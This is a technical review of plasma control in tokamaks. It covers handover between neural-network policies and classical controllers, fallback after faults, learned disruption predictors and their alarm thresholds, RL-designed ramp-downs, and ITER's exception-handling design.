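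EXL-50U's operational PID loop computes a change in voltage and adds it to the previous voltage. Starting the loop from the voltage that the network last applied removes most of the jump at handover, but the derivative term also needs the last two position errors. If both were stored as zero, a 1-millimetre error would cause a spike of about 100 volts with the experimental gains and a 0.1-millisecond cycle. The PID loop therefore has to keep recording the position while the network is in control.

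A plain policy network has no integral term to adjust. The TCV policy computes its voltages from the present measurements and targets, without using the last classical command, so its first voltage may differ from that command. The coil's inductance limits the effect of this jump because it prevents the current from changing instantly. In a 10-millihenry coil, for example, an extra 100 volts changes the current by only about 10 amperes in the first millisecond. The network can correct its command several times in that millisecond, provided it can control the plasma from its state at handover.

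Some networks do receive a record of past errors. Tracey and colleagues gave their policy the average error since it started:

$$e_t^{IF} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the plasma-current error at step $i$. This average can never exceed the largest error, so it does not wind up like an integral. But it responds more and more slowly: after one second at 10,000 steps a second, a new measurement has a weight of only one in 10,000. If a supervisor removed the network and later brought it back, the PCS would need to restart the average, or the network would act partly on errors from before the interruption.

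### Which plasmas a policy can take over

A smooth command at handover does not help if the policy cannot control the plasma. The state of the plasma and machine at handover includes the plasma's position, velocity, current, shape and internal profiles, as well as the currents in the coils and vessel wall. A policy can take over from a given state if it can reach its targets from that state without crossing a limit. The states it can take over from change during the shot because the targets change. For example, a policy that can take over a nearly round plasma at 0.1 seconds may fail with the same plasma at 0.6 seconds, when its targets include an X-point.

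The starting conditions in training strongly influence this set. Degrave and colleagues started each simulated run with a plasma reconstructed from an earlier TCV shot at the planned handover time. For single plasmas, they varied the resistivity, pressure and current profile, and added a random offset to the power supplies. For "droplets", two separate plasmas in one vessel, they also varied the starting currents in the ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current. So each policy learned to take over around one planned point in the shot.

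To save time, Tracey and colleagues later split long training runs into sections and started some simulations partway through the shot. This cut the training needed for a near-maximum score from about 40 hours to 10. It also trained the policy on starts from several plasma shapes. The calculated starting states left out the currents induced in the vessel wall, and the TCV test ran the whole sequence in order, so it did not test a takeover in the middle.

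Simulations by Tracey and colleagues give some idea of how a policy performs outside its training conditions. The policy scored 98.5 out of 100 on its original task and 97.3 with the target shape moved down by 2 centimetres. The score fell to 84.7 with a 10-centimetre shift and to 33.5 with a 20-centimetre shift, because the policy failed to form the X-point. The simulations changed the target and not the starting plasma, so they do not measure the takeover range directly. They do suggest that a policy can tolerate a small mismatch and still fail with a large one.

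At EXL-50U, the timing of the handover could matter even within one shot. Each training run ended if the plasma moved 5 centimetres from the midplane, and the machine's PID loop commonly leaves vertical oscillations of about 5 centimetres in divertor plasmas. The basic policy receives the plasma's position but not its velocity, so one measurement does not show whether the plasma is moving away from the midplane or returning to it. A supervisor could delay the handover until the plasma was near the midplane and moving slowly.

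### Preset handovers on TCV

In Degrave and colleagues' experiments, TCV's conventional controller formed the plasma and held its position and current until a preset time, when the policy took over all 19 coil voltages. In the first demonstration, the handover came 0.0872 seconds into the shot, while the plasma still had low elongation and was relatively easy to control.

The policy stabilised the current at 110,000 amperes, raised it to 150,000, and then elongated the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and formed an X-point. Towards the end, it returned the plasma to the shape it had at handover and lowered the current to 70,000 amperes so that the shot could end safely. The network therefore controlled much of the ramp-down as well as the flat-top. Returning to a shape that is easier to control would also be sensible before giving control back to a classical controller.

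Tracey and colleagues handed control to their policies at 0.45 seconds. In the simplest task, the policy only had to hold the plasma current and shape for one second. In shot 77501, the shape error started small but grew. They suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range and that its effects on the coil currents accumulated. Checking only the first few milliseconds would have missed this problem, so the plasma control system needs to keep checking the policy after the handover.

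In the more demanding shot 77505, the policy brought two X-points from 34 centimetres apart to about 6.7 centimetres, close to a configuration called a perfect snowflake. The plasma's vertical oscillations grew, and its boundary began switching between the two X-points. The plasma disrupted 0.578 seconds after the handover.

Neither TCV paper describes an automatic return to the classical controller. Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on machines that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, because training cannot guarantee that a policy will avoid them. The risk was acceptable for a research shot on TCV. The TCV results show that a policy can take over successfully, but not whether a classical controller could have recovered a plasma such as the one in shot 77505.

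### Keeping the classical controller running

*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a later TCV design in which a network calculates targets for the coil currents but does not take control of the coils. The Grad–Shafranov equation describes the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic forces. Solving it in reverse means finding the coil currents that would produce a desired plasma shape. The network approximates this calculation using the target shape and real-time estimates of the plasma's internal state.

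Classical controllers then bring the coils to the requested currents and hold the plasma's position. They run from the start of the shot, first following preprogrammed coil currents. At the handover, the PCS gradually replaces these with the network's targets:

$$I_{target} = (1-w)\,I_{programmed} + w\,I_{network}$$

The weight $w$ rises linearly from 0 to 1. In shot 87970, the rise began at 0.175 seconds and took 25 milliseconds. If the network failed, the same method could return control to the preprogrammed targets without interrupting vertical control, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing this. The programmed currents would also have to suit the plasma at that moment, and they might not if the network had moved the plasma far from the original plan.

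The network's errors in predicting coil currents are usually small, at most about 18 amperes in half of the test cases and about 105 amperes in 99 per cent. The design's main weakness is that it does not measure the remaining shape error and correct it. In one of the first experiments, the boundary stayed about 7 millimetres from its target on average. The network and the classical controllers can also work against each other, so Wang and colleagues recommend limiting how quickly the network's requests change.

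Shot 87970 also tested an early ramp-down. A simple state machine monitored how much capacity the ohmic coils had left to drive the plasma current. When this fell below a threshold, it sent new targets to the network, and the controllers lowered the plasma current and elongation as intended. But the rapid fall in current falsely triggered TCV's disruption interlock, which disabled hardware and caused a real disruption.

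Wang and colleagues suggest changing the interlock's thresholds or sending it advance notice of planned changes. Advance notice would make the interlock partly dependent on the PCS, and a faulty PCS could then signal a ramp-down during a real disruption. A slower ramp-down would avoid the conflict when there is enough time. Engineers need to test the fallback together with the interlock, because the two can cause a disruption even when both work as designed.

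### Returning control on HL-3

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* describes a policy that sets 17 coil voltages 1,000 times a second, using the plasma current and six measures of shape and position. A PID controller forms the plasma and runs it until 1.6 seconds into the shot. The policy then takes over for a preset period, after which control returns to the PID controller during the same shot. The policy was trained only on a half-second part of the flat-top, so it had not learned to end a shot.

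The team planned the handover for 1.5 seconds, when the training runs began. Other experiments on the same shots switched off their heating at about that time, so the team delayed the handover by 100 milliseconds to avoid the disturbance. The policy therefore took over later than in training, and from a somewhat different plasma.

During each transition, the PCS blends the two controllers' voltage commands. The incoming controller's weight rises linearly over 10 milliseconds in the first campaign and 30 in the second. HL-3 clips voltage changes to 20 volts per millisecond, so closing a 100-volt difference would take at least 5 milliseconds.

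Even a gradual handover can change the plasma noticeably. In HL-3 shot 12781, the plasma current fluctuated briefly before the policy corrected it, and elongation rose from 1.30 to 1.40 in the first 30 milliseconds. Some change was unavoidable because the policy controlled the plasma's shape, whereas the PID controller regulated only its position and current.

The first campaign produced three usable shots out of eight, each with a policy window of 100 milliseconds. The return to PID often ended in a disruption. The team explains that the PID controller and a fast vertical control system, which was still under development, had limited ability to suppress the voltage variations that appeared after the switch.

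The second campaign used the same policy with a more mature vertical control system. Three of its five shots ran under the policy, for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds, and none of the three disrupted. The better vertical control probably helped, but the transition was also three times as long. Three usable shots in each campaign are too few to separate the two effects.

One of these shots, 12777, also tested operation without feedback. The team held the coil voltages constant for 30 milliseconds after the policy's window, and the plasma's current and shape began to oscillate. This test suggests that holding the last command is a poor fallback for the coils, though it can be acceptable for a heating beam.

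The table compares these designs with the one on EXL-50U. In every case, a conventional controller forms the plasma.

| Experiment | What the network sets | When it takes over | How its control ends | Automatic return after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 | 19 coil voltages | Preset time, 0.0872 s in the first demonstration | Policy lowers the current in the first demonstration | None described |
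| TCV, 2023 | 19 coil voltages | 0.45 s | Planned end of the task, or disruption in shot 77505 | None described |
| TCV, 2026 | Coil-current targets | 0.175 s in shot 87970, with a 25 ms blend | Network supplies targets for the ramp-down | None described, but classical loops run throughout |
| HL-3 | 17 coil voltages | 1.6 s, with a 10 or 30 ms blend | Preset return to PID | None described |
| EXL-50U | Voltage of one vertical-control circuit | Preset time, 0.55 s in shot 20177 | Preset return to the ordinary PCS | None described |

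### Planning in advance on KSTAR

In their KSTAR work of 2021 and 2022, Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks that designed trajectories for plasma quantities such as beta before the shot. Classical control loops then carried out those trajectories. Degrave and colleagues note that experiments on KSTAR verified the 2021 method.

This arrangement needs no handover to a network during the shot. Operators can inspect the whole trajectory beforehand and reject it if it exceeds a limit. But the network cannot respond if the plasma behaves differently from the prediction, so the supervisor still needs a way to replace the trajectory.

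### Switching back after a fault

A planned return happens at a known time, usually with a stable plasma. For an unplanned return, the PCS needs a trigger that detects the problem early, a classical controller that is ready, enough time to switch, and a plasma that this controller can still recover.

The trigger should respond to signs of trouble before control is lost. In TCV shot 77505, growing vertical oscillations or repeated switching between X-points could have served as a warning. A limit on position error alone might not detect an oscillation until it became large. A limit on the oscillation's amplitude over several cycles would detect the growth earlier, but would have to avoid tripping on harmless oscillations.

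Returning control to the classical controller has to account for the coil currents as well as the controller's integral terms. Degrave and colleagues explain that different coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape. They found that their policy drove the plasma current with varying combinations of coils, while conventional designs usually keep the ohmic and shaping coils separate. After half a second of network control, the coil currents may therefore be far from the values the classical controller's plan assumes. If the controller immediately tried to restore those values, it could disturb an otherwise stable plasma. It should start from the measured currents and move gradually to a configuration it can hold.

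The classical controller also needs suitable targets. If it had taken over in shot 77505 and continued to bring the X-points together, it would have had to control the same difficult plasma. Moving to a less elongated shape would be safer, if there were time. A supervisor such as SAMONE could store the targets for that shape as part of a backup scenario.

The time available depends on how far the plasma has moved and how strongly the coils can push it back. A simple model is

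$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma\,(z - z_c), \qquad |z_c| \le z_{max}$$

Here $z$ is the vertical displacement, $\gamma$ is its growth rate, and $z_c$ represents the coils' correction. At full strength, the coils can just stop a plasma displaced by $z_{max}$. Beyond that point, the plasma keeps moving outward even if the classical controller immediately commands the maximum correction. A late switch to the classical controller can therefore fail even when that controller is working perfectly.

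Suppose $z_{max}$ is 3 centimetres and the network stops correcting the position when the plasma is 5 millimetres off target. At TCV's lower growth rate of 150 per second, the plasma would reach the limit in 12 milliseconds. The TCV supervisor's delay of about 10 milliseconds would leave only about 2 milliseconds to change controllers and build up the field. At 1,400 per second, the plasma would reach the limit in 1.3 milliseconds, before the supervisor had responded.

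The gradual blending that helps in a planned handover can make an emergency worse. Suppose a failed network sends a constant command while the PCS blends in a classical controller over a time $T$. If the classical controller needs half its full strength to stop the displacement growing, the plasma continues to move away during the first half of the blend. In a simple model without delays or voltage limits, the displacement grows by a factor of

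$$e^{\gamma T/4}$$

before it starts to shrink. With a 30-millisecond blend and a growth rate of 150 per second, a 5-millimetre displacement would reach about 15 millimetres. At 1,400 per second, the plasma would hit the wall long before the blend was complete.

In an emergency, the PCS should switch at once and accept a jump in the command. Starting the integral term from the network's last voltage can also be a mistake. If a failed network commands 180 volts when the plasma needs −60, a bumpless transfer starts at the same wrong 180 volts. The last value from before the fault would be a better starting point, if the detector can identify when the fault began.

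The fallback for a fast-growing vertical instability has to run in the fast control loop and have its own simple trigger. Keeping a classical vertical loop running throughout, as in the 2026 TCV design, avoids the need to switch vertical controllers. The supervisor then has more time to replace a network that controls only shape or heating, because the classical loop maintains vertical control in the meantime.

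## Using learned disruption predictors to start a ramp-down or mitigation

If neither a neural network nor a classical controller can keep a plasma stable, the plasma control system (PCS) has to end the shot with as little damage as possible. It can ramp the plasma down if there is enough time, or request mitigation if there is not. Both responses require a warning, which a learned disruption predictor can provide. This is a model trained on past shots to turn each new set of measurements into a score that rises as a disruption becomes more likely. The PCS then needs a rule for acting on the score.

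### From a score to an action

*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) calls this rule the alarm policy. It is usually a threshold, sometimes with a persistence requirement, such as five consecutive scores above it. Engineers also have to decide how much warning the response needs. If mitigation takes 40 milliseconds to work, an alarm 20 milliseconds before the disruption counts as a miss.

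The training labels affect how well a predictor suits a particular response. Koshizuka and Yaguchi compared several kinds of label on recorded shots from DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT. One network was trained to predict only whether a shot would end in a disruption. Its successful alarms typically came more than a second before the disruption on DIII-D and EAST, but its scores also rose early in healthy shots, causing false alarms. Other models were trained to predict whether a disruption would occur within a fixed period, such as the next 120 milliseconds. On each machine, the best of these did better than survival models, which estimate the distribution of the time to disruption.

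The label normally jumps from 0 to 1 a fixed time before the disruption, although the plasma does not change abruptly then. Making the label rise gradually improved the alarms on all three machines. On DIII-D, it raised the F1 score from 0.13 to 0.38, which is still poor compared with a perfect score of 1. F1 combines the share of disruptions detected in time with the share of alarms that are correct.

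Predictors are less accurate when they have to warn earlier. At a 40-millisecond deadline, the model with gradual labels scored 0.82 on DIII-D for ranking disruptive shots above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.15. At 300 milliseconds, no version of the model scored above 0.50 on any of the machines. A predictor that is good enough to trigger mitigation may therefore be much less reliable for starting a ramp-down, which needs an earlier warning.

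The three main responses need different alarms:

| Response | Warning needed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust heating, gas or shape | Tens to hundreds of ms | Some performance |
| Ramp down | At least 200 ms for a fast ramp-down on DIII-D | The rest of the shot |
| Mitigate | About 30 to 50 ms | The rest of the shot, stress on the machine and a longer wait before the next shot |

In principle, the costs determine the thresholds. Suppose a response costs $C$ and always prevents a disruption that would cost $H$. The PCS should act when the probability $p$ of a disruption satisfies

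$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a disruption is as bad as losing ten shots and a ramp-down is as bad as losing one, the PCS should ramp down when the probability of a disruption exceeds 10 per cent. If mitigation is as bad as losing three shots, its threshold should be 30 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the score is a true probability, and many scores are not. The model with gradual labels, for example, outputs a value between the probabilities for two different periods. Engineers therefore usually choose thresholds by testing them on past shots.

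Using one score with three thresholds also assumes that the risk rises slowly enough to try each response in turn. Locked modes can develop over tens of milliseconds, while impurities can build up over hundreds. If the score jumps from 0.05 to 0.9 between readings, it crosses all three thresholds at once, and there may be time only for mitigation. With a separate predictor for each response, engineers could match the training period to the warning time that response needs.

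### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate predictor can produce many false alarms if most shots are healthy. Suppose 10 of 100 shots would disrupt, and the predictor detects 95 per cent of disruptions and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of healthy shots. On average, it gives 9.5 true alarms and 4.5 false ones, so about a third of its alarms are false. In general, the false share is

$$\frac{(1-r)f}{(1-r)f + rd}$$

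where $r$ is the share of shots that would disrupt, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate in healthy shots.

| Predictor | Shots that would disrupt | Detected | Healthy shots with an alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 95% | 5% | 32% |
| Same predictor on a more reliable machine | 1% | 95% | 5% | 84% |
| Same predictor with fewer false alarms | 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 9% |

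The second row is a problem for ITER, where few shots should disrupt. If every alarm started a ramp-down, the PCS would end about five healthy shots for each disruption it avoided.

The length of the shot matters too. Suppose a predictor runs every 10 milliseconds and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at each step. A 5-second flat-top has 500 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

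$$1-(1-0.0001)^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

Over a 400-second ITER burn, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 98 per cent. Keeping it at 5 per cent would require a false-alarm chance per step of about 1 in 780,000. If the predictor ran every millisecond with the original chance per step, the chance of a false alarm within 5 seconds would rise to 39 per cent. A false-alarm rate per step therefore means little unless the developers also state how often the predictor runs.

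In real shots, readings at different time steps are not independent. If false readings came in bursts of ten, the same false-reading rate per step would affect only about 0.5 per cent of 5-second shots, but a rule requiring five such readings in a row would not remove those bursts.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi also count false alarms per day of healthy plasma. They set their thresholds so that about 1 per cent of healthy shots would raise an alarm. Because DIII-D shots last only a few seconds, this corresponds to about 220 false alarms in 24 hours of plasma, or roughly one per 400-second ITER burn.

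The thresholds may also need resetting whenever engineers retrain the predictor. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained the same model three times on the same DIII-D data, changing only the random starting point. The three versions' ranking scores stayed between 0.77 and 0.87, but their F1 scores were 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. The choice of shots used to set the threshold contributed to this variation. On a system such as PACMAN, where the team can install a retrained model within a week, each version would need its own threshold test.

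### Disruptivity and tearability on DIII-D

Fu, Eldon and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning control for disruption and tearing mode avoidance*, connected a learned predictor to DIII-D's ramp-down. They chose this phase because it had accounted for 41 per cent of the machine's disruptions since 2012. They aimed to end each plasma without a disruption, or at least to bring the current below 0.3 million amperes before one occurred. This corresponds to about 3 million amperes on ITER, a level at which they considered a disruption tolerable.

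The predictor averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by a series of yes-or-no tests. The team trained each tree on a different random sample of data from 1,906 disruptive shots and 2,000 non-disruptive ones. For each signal, the software calculated the mean, variance and trend over the last 100 milliseconds, and over each half and third of that period. The output, called disruptivity, is roughly the probability of a disruption in the next 250 milliseconds.

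The team first tested the predictor on recorded shots, counting an alarm after five consecutive scores above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.25, the predictor detected about 95 per cent of disruptions, with a median warning of 320 milliseconds, and raised alarms in about 15 per cent of healthy shots. At those rates, if one shot in ten would disrupt, 59 per cent of all alarms would be false. For the experiment, the team raised the threshold to 0.4, which reduced the median warning to 250 milliseconds. An alarm then triggered DIII-D's fault-response system, ONFR, to bring the current down within 200 milliseconds.

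A median warning of 250 milliseconds leaves little margin, since half of the warnings are shorter. In an earlier test without control, at the 0.25 threshold, one shot had a 400-millisecond warning and another had only 70 milliseconds. With 70 milliseconds, the fast ramp-down would have been about a third complete when the plasma disrupted. The ramp-down could still have helped, because a disruption at lower current does less damage.

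The team tested the controller in a session covering shots 176318 to 176349. It triggered the fast ramp-down in seven shots, and all seven either avoided a disruption or disrupted below 300,000 amperes. In shot 176339, for example, the alarm came 0.8 seconds into the ramp-down, and the plasma disrupted 0.21 seconds later at about 50,000 amperes. The predictor missed one disruption, which occurred at 360,000 amperes in shot 176319.

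These results are encouraging, but some of the seven plasmas might have ended safely without the faster ramp-down. With no failures in seven attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 35 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A missing coil calibration had also corrupted one of the predictor's inputs, the radial magnetic field signal, which helps to reveal locked modes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused errors in the score.

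For the flat-top, they trained a similar predictor for 2/1 tearing modes and used its score, tearability, to control the beams. The controller raised the beam power to improve performance when tearability was below 0.33 and lowered it when tearability was above 0.35. An alarm at 0.4 signalled that a stronger response, such as microwaves aimed at the mode, might be needed. In tests on recorded shots, a threshold of 0.35 detected 63 per cent of tearing modes, with false alarms in less than 3 per cent of the other shots. A threshold of 0.16 detected more than 90 per cent, but its median warning time was over 600 milliseconds, so the controller would have cut the power well before it needed to.

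Fu and colleagues describe the tearability test on DIII-D as successful. Because the tearability score adjusts the beams continuously, a small error reduces performance only slightly, whereas a false disruptivity alarm shuts the plasma down in a fifth of a second.

### Predictors that trigger mitigation or avoidance

*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other tokamaks that have connected learned predictors to a range of actions. On DIII-D, a random-forest predictor called DPRF, which also averages many decision trees, ran inside the PCS for more than 900 shots and gave warnings of several hundred milliseconds. On J-TEXT, a Chinese tokamak, a neural network predicts density-limit disruptions about 40 milliseconds ahead, and the control system immediately closes the gas valve, a mild response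 that does little harm if the alarm is false.

DPRF also triggered mitigation on EAST. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of high-density EAST disruptions using random forest*, ran it without giving it control for part of the 2019–2020 campaign, and used its alarm to trigger neon injection in dedicated high-density experiments. More recently, according to Zhou and colleagues, KSTAR combined real-time learned prediction with mitigation in plasmas of around 1 million amperes, in work the KSTAR team published in 2025.

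The neural network on EXL-50U reads eight signals, including plasma current, density, radiation and position, and produces a score every millisecond. The delay from measurement to command slightly exceeded 1 millisecond in only three of 10,000 timing measurements. The network was slower for about the first 200 milliseconds after starting, so the team recommends warming it up before the shot.

In an online test on 160 shots, the network detected 42 of 51 disruptions at least 15 milliseconds ahead. It raised false alarms in 18 of 109 healthy shots, so 30 per cent of its alarms were false. That share looks acceptable partly because almost a third of the shots disrupted. If only one shot in ten had disrupted, 64 per cent of the alarms would have been false at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

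The team also tested the gas valve, which opens fully within 0.5 milliseconds. In shot 14814, the plasma began to lose its heat about 5 milliseconds after the trigger, and the current began to collapse about 8 milliseconds later. The 15-millisecond warning therefore seems long enough. But Zhou and colleagues do not show a shot in which the predictor itself fired the valve, so their results are better evidence for the predictor and the valve separately than for the two working together.

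The strongest recent evidence of disruption avoidance comes from KSTAR experiments with DECAF, which relies mainly on physical models rather than a trained network. When its forecaster issues a Level 2 warning of a vertical displacement event (VDE), the software compares a calculated stability value with a target of 1.3. A proportional controller then changes the plasma's elongation according to the difference (Sabbagh, 2025). Three plasmas from these experiments, shown by Columbia University, make the benefit clearer than a count of alarms would: one disrupted, one avoided the disruption with DECAF, and one used improved settings.

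*High-Accuracy Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting for database analysis and real-time application* reports that DECAF's forecasts of locking modes triggered controlled shutdowns, mitigation or avoidance, depending on the situation. Learned predictors have triggered similar actions on several machines, but the published results do not yet show one choosing among all three as reliably as DECAF.

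### Designing a ramp-down that does not disrupt

An alarm is little use if the ramp-down causes a disruption. For example, if the current drops by half while the density drops by only 20 per cent, the Greenwald fraction rises by 60 per cent. An elongated plasma may become vertically unstable, but shrinking it quickly can lower the edge safety factor and trigger other instabilities.

*Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* used reinforcement learning (RL) to balance these risks in simulations of SPARC, an upcoming US tokamak. The policy controlled the current, heating, fuelling and shape, and had to lower the current from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million. It trained in a fast model fitted to 336 simulated ramp-downs, with uncertain quantities such as confinement and radiation varied at random.

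The policy also receives the limits as inputs, so if operators decide that a lower pressure limit is safer, they can generate new trajectories in seconds without retraining. The paper proposes using the policy to prepare a library of trajectories for different plasma conditions, which people can check before a shot. As with the trajectories planned in advance on KSTAR, this avoids running the network during the shot but loses its feedback.

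The paper compared the two approaches in a more detailed simulator. The policy, running with feedback, mostly stayed within the limits. A fixed trajectory optimised for many conditions did about as well in most respects but clearly exceeded the limit on internal inductance, a measure of how strongly the current concentrates in the plasma's centre. Neither approach had been shown to work on SPARC, which was not yet operating.

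*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of designed ramp-down trajectories on a real tokamak. "Predict-first" means the team recorded its predictions before running the shot. Their model combined physical equations with neural networks and was trained on 311 TCV ramp-downs. Only five of these came from the high-performance conditions the team wanted to control, and all five were incomplete. The team then used reinforcement learning to design trajectories for current, elongation, plasma size and beam power. They programmed these into the plasma control system by hand, so no learned controller ran during the shots.

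| TCV shots | What the team tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Original ramp-down | Disrupted at about 80,000 A with 4 kJ of stored energy |
| 81635 | First RL trajectory | Reached the goals of 40,000 A and 0.5 kJ, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Fixing an old software fault that affected the plasma's shape | Debugging shots |
| 81751 | RL trajectory with the fault fixed | VDE |
| 81830, 82875, 82876 | Training that included shape errors | Ended at low current and energy |
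| 82877, 82878 | Current raised from 140,000 to 170,000 A, with no earlier ramp-down data | Both ended successfully |

In shot 81751, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, and the vertical growth rate rose about tenfold. The team added random gap errors to the training. The new trajectory kept the plasma larger and closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilise it. In shot 82875, similar gap errors hardly changed the growth rate. The original trajectory had been more stable when followed exactly, so ignoring control errors during design would have led to the wrong choice of trajectory.

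Shot 82877 was an unplanned test of robustness. It lost beam power and began the ramp-down with a tearing mode. The model included neither, but the plasma still ended without a disruption.

The experiment involved only nine shots. The improvement in final stored energy over the five earlier high-performance ramp-downs was statistically significant, but the improvement in final current was significant only when the team left out the two debugging shots. Wang and colleagues urge caution for this reason, and because factors such as wall condition can change the results from day to day. They also note that the RL trajectories were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones.

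These trajectories were designed for planned shot endings, but a predictor's alarm could come at any current, with a mode already growing. The PCS would then need a trajectory suited to that state. A library of trajectories could help if it covered enough starting points. Otherwise, the PCS would have to generate one during the shot, as ASDEX Upgrade does for its soft landing.

### A new machine with few disruptions

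A new tokamak has no disruption data for training a predictor, and operators of a large one want to avoid disruptions. Testing a predictor also requires many disruptions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a predictor detects at least 95 per cent of disruptions, engineers would need to test it on 59 disruptions without a miss. At a disruption rate of 1 per cent, that would take about 5,900 shots. ITER may survive only one or two unmitigated disruptions at high current, so its operators cannot use this test to show that a predictor is reliable at full power.

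Data from other tokamaks can improve a disruption predictor. Zhu and Rea (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, trained a neural network on different combinations of data from C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST. Adding disruptive shots from the other two machines improved predictions for each one, whereas healthy shots were machine-specific. This suits a new tokamak, which can safely collect its own healthy shots and use disruptive shots from other machines, although the three machines studied may differ less from one another than from ITER.

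*Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) uses anomaly detection, which learns what normal plasmas look like and flags departures from them, so it needs fewer examples of disruptions. But every new type of experiment also departs from earlier plasmas and could cause false alarms until the detector adapts.

Results from low-power operation may not carry over to higher power, even on the same machine. Wang and colleagues cite a JET campaign in which raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the disruption rate from about 20 to about 50 per cent. On TCV, they retrained their model several times on new shots at 140,000 amperes before raising the current once, to 170,000. Retraining took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. Retraining on new shots suits ramp-down design because every shot provides data about the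 ramp-down. A disruption predictor would improve more slowly, since successful shots contain no disruptions.

### When a learned controller changes the shots

A disruption predictor learns from shots run by earlier controllers. A new learned controller may produce different plasmas, so the predictor's error rates can change even if nobody alters the predictor.

Some of a disruption predictor's inputs depend directly on the controller. In Fu and colleagues' predictor, the difference between the actual and target plasma current was the third most important signal. If a neural policy leaves a small steady error in the current, it could raise the disruption score throughout a healthy shot. A policy that corrects the current very accurately could hide a developing problem from the predictor until the coils run out of capacity.

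On EXL-50U, a disruption predictor's false alarm rate on healthy shots was 7.2 per cent when Zhou and colleagues mixed shots from different periods in training and testing, and 16.5 per cent when they tested on later shots. The detection rate hardly changed. The tests differed in other ways too, but the team says that operating conditions vary between periods and that mixing periods gives more favourable results. A learned controller did not cause the change in EXL-50U's shots, but one could cause a similar shift on its first day of use.

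The change is greater if the controller uses the predictor's score. Suppose 10 of 100 shots would disrupt, and the predictor detects 9.5 of them on average. If the controller uses the score to prevent 9 of those, one disruption remains, and the predictor detects it half the time. The measured detection rate falls from 95 to 50 per cent because the controller has prevented mainly the disruptions that the predictor could recognise. With 4.5 false alarms for every 0.5 true ones, 90 per cent of the remaining alarms are false, so the predictor is now a poor trigger for mitigation, even though far fewer shots disrupt.

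Preventing disruptions also affects the training data. If an alarm starts a ramp-down and the plasma ends safely, the database may record a healthy shot with a false alarm. Koshizuka and Yaguchi label every moment of a non-disruptive shot as safe, which is reasonable for ordinary shots. But if shots saved by an alarm were labelled the same way, the next predictor would learn to ignore the warning signs that triggered the alarm. Engineers could avoid this by recording when the controller or supervisor intervened and leaving the moments just before each intervention out of the training data.

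Engineers can quickly collect enough healthy shots from the new controller to reset the predictor's alarm threshold. Checking that the predictor still detects disruptions takes much longer because disruptions are rarer. The mitigation alarm should therefore not depend only on the score that the controller uses to avoid disruptions. A separate locked-mode detector, for example, could catch some of the cases that both the controller and the predictor miss.

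## How ITER plans to handle exceptions and forecast events

ITER's designers must choose detectors, responses and mitigation triggers before the machine has produced a plasma, so they have no ITER disruptions to learn from. Their design papers describe what the plasma control system (PCS) should do when a shot departs from its plan, how far ahead it should forecast problems, and how engineers can test its responses in simulation.

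### When an event becomes an exception

*Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation*, a set of slides from 2020, defines an event as an unusual occurrence that might matter for control, and an exception as an event that requires a change in the method of control. In TCV shot 62441, a gyrotron tripped while no task was using it, which would count as an event. If a tearing-mode controller had needed that gyrotron, the trip would have been an exception.

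The PCS handles an event in four steps. It detects the event from processed measurements, checks whether the context calls for a change of control, ranks the exceptions if several occur together, and selects the actions. According to Humphreys and colleagues, the context can include the phase of the shot, the stored energy and the plasma current.

The response to an exception can change a controller's gains or targets, the diagnostics it reads, or the actuators it uses. The ordinary control functions continue to control the plasma throughout and must still meet their normal requirements.

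Humphreys and colleagues warn against listing every possible state and transition. Ten kinds of exception can form 720 sequences of three different exceptions. They suggest mapping many exceptions to a few general responses. For example, one shutdown routine could calculate the coil currents, fuelling and heating from the plasma's state at that moment. Engineers could then verify that routine under many simulated conditions instead of preparing hundreds of separate shutdowns.

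### Three classes of exception handling

In *Preliminary Exception Handling Analysis for the ITER Plasma Control System*, Raupp, Pautasso and colleagues studied ITER's first plasma and early operation and found that three classes of exception handling covered every case. The table adds examples from the 2020 slides and from Humphreys and colleagues. The class given for each example is inferred.

| Class | What changes | Example |
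|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour of one control function | A controller switches to a backup signal when a sensor fails |
| 2 | The structure of connected controllers | Coils normally used against bursts from the plasma's edge help with vertical control |
| 3 | The control goal, which modifies the overall control system | After an unrecoverable fault, the PCS stops pursuing the planned scenario and shuts the plasma down |

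The impact of the response increases from the first class to the third. As on ASDEX Upgrade, the PCS handles exceptions locally and involves the supervisor only if local handling is impossible or has failed.

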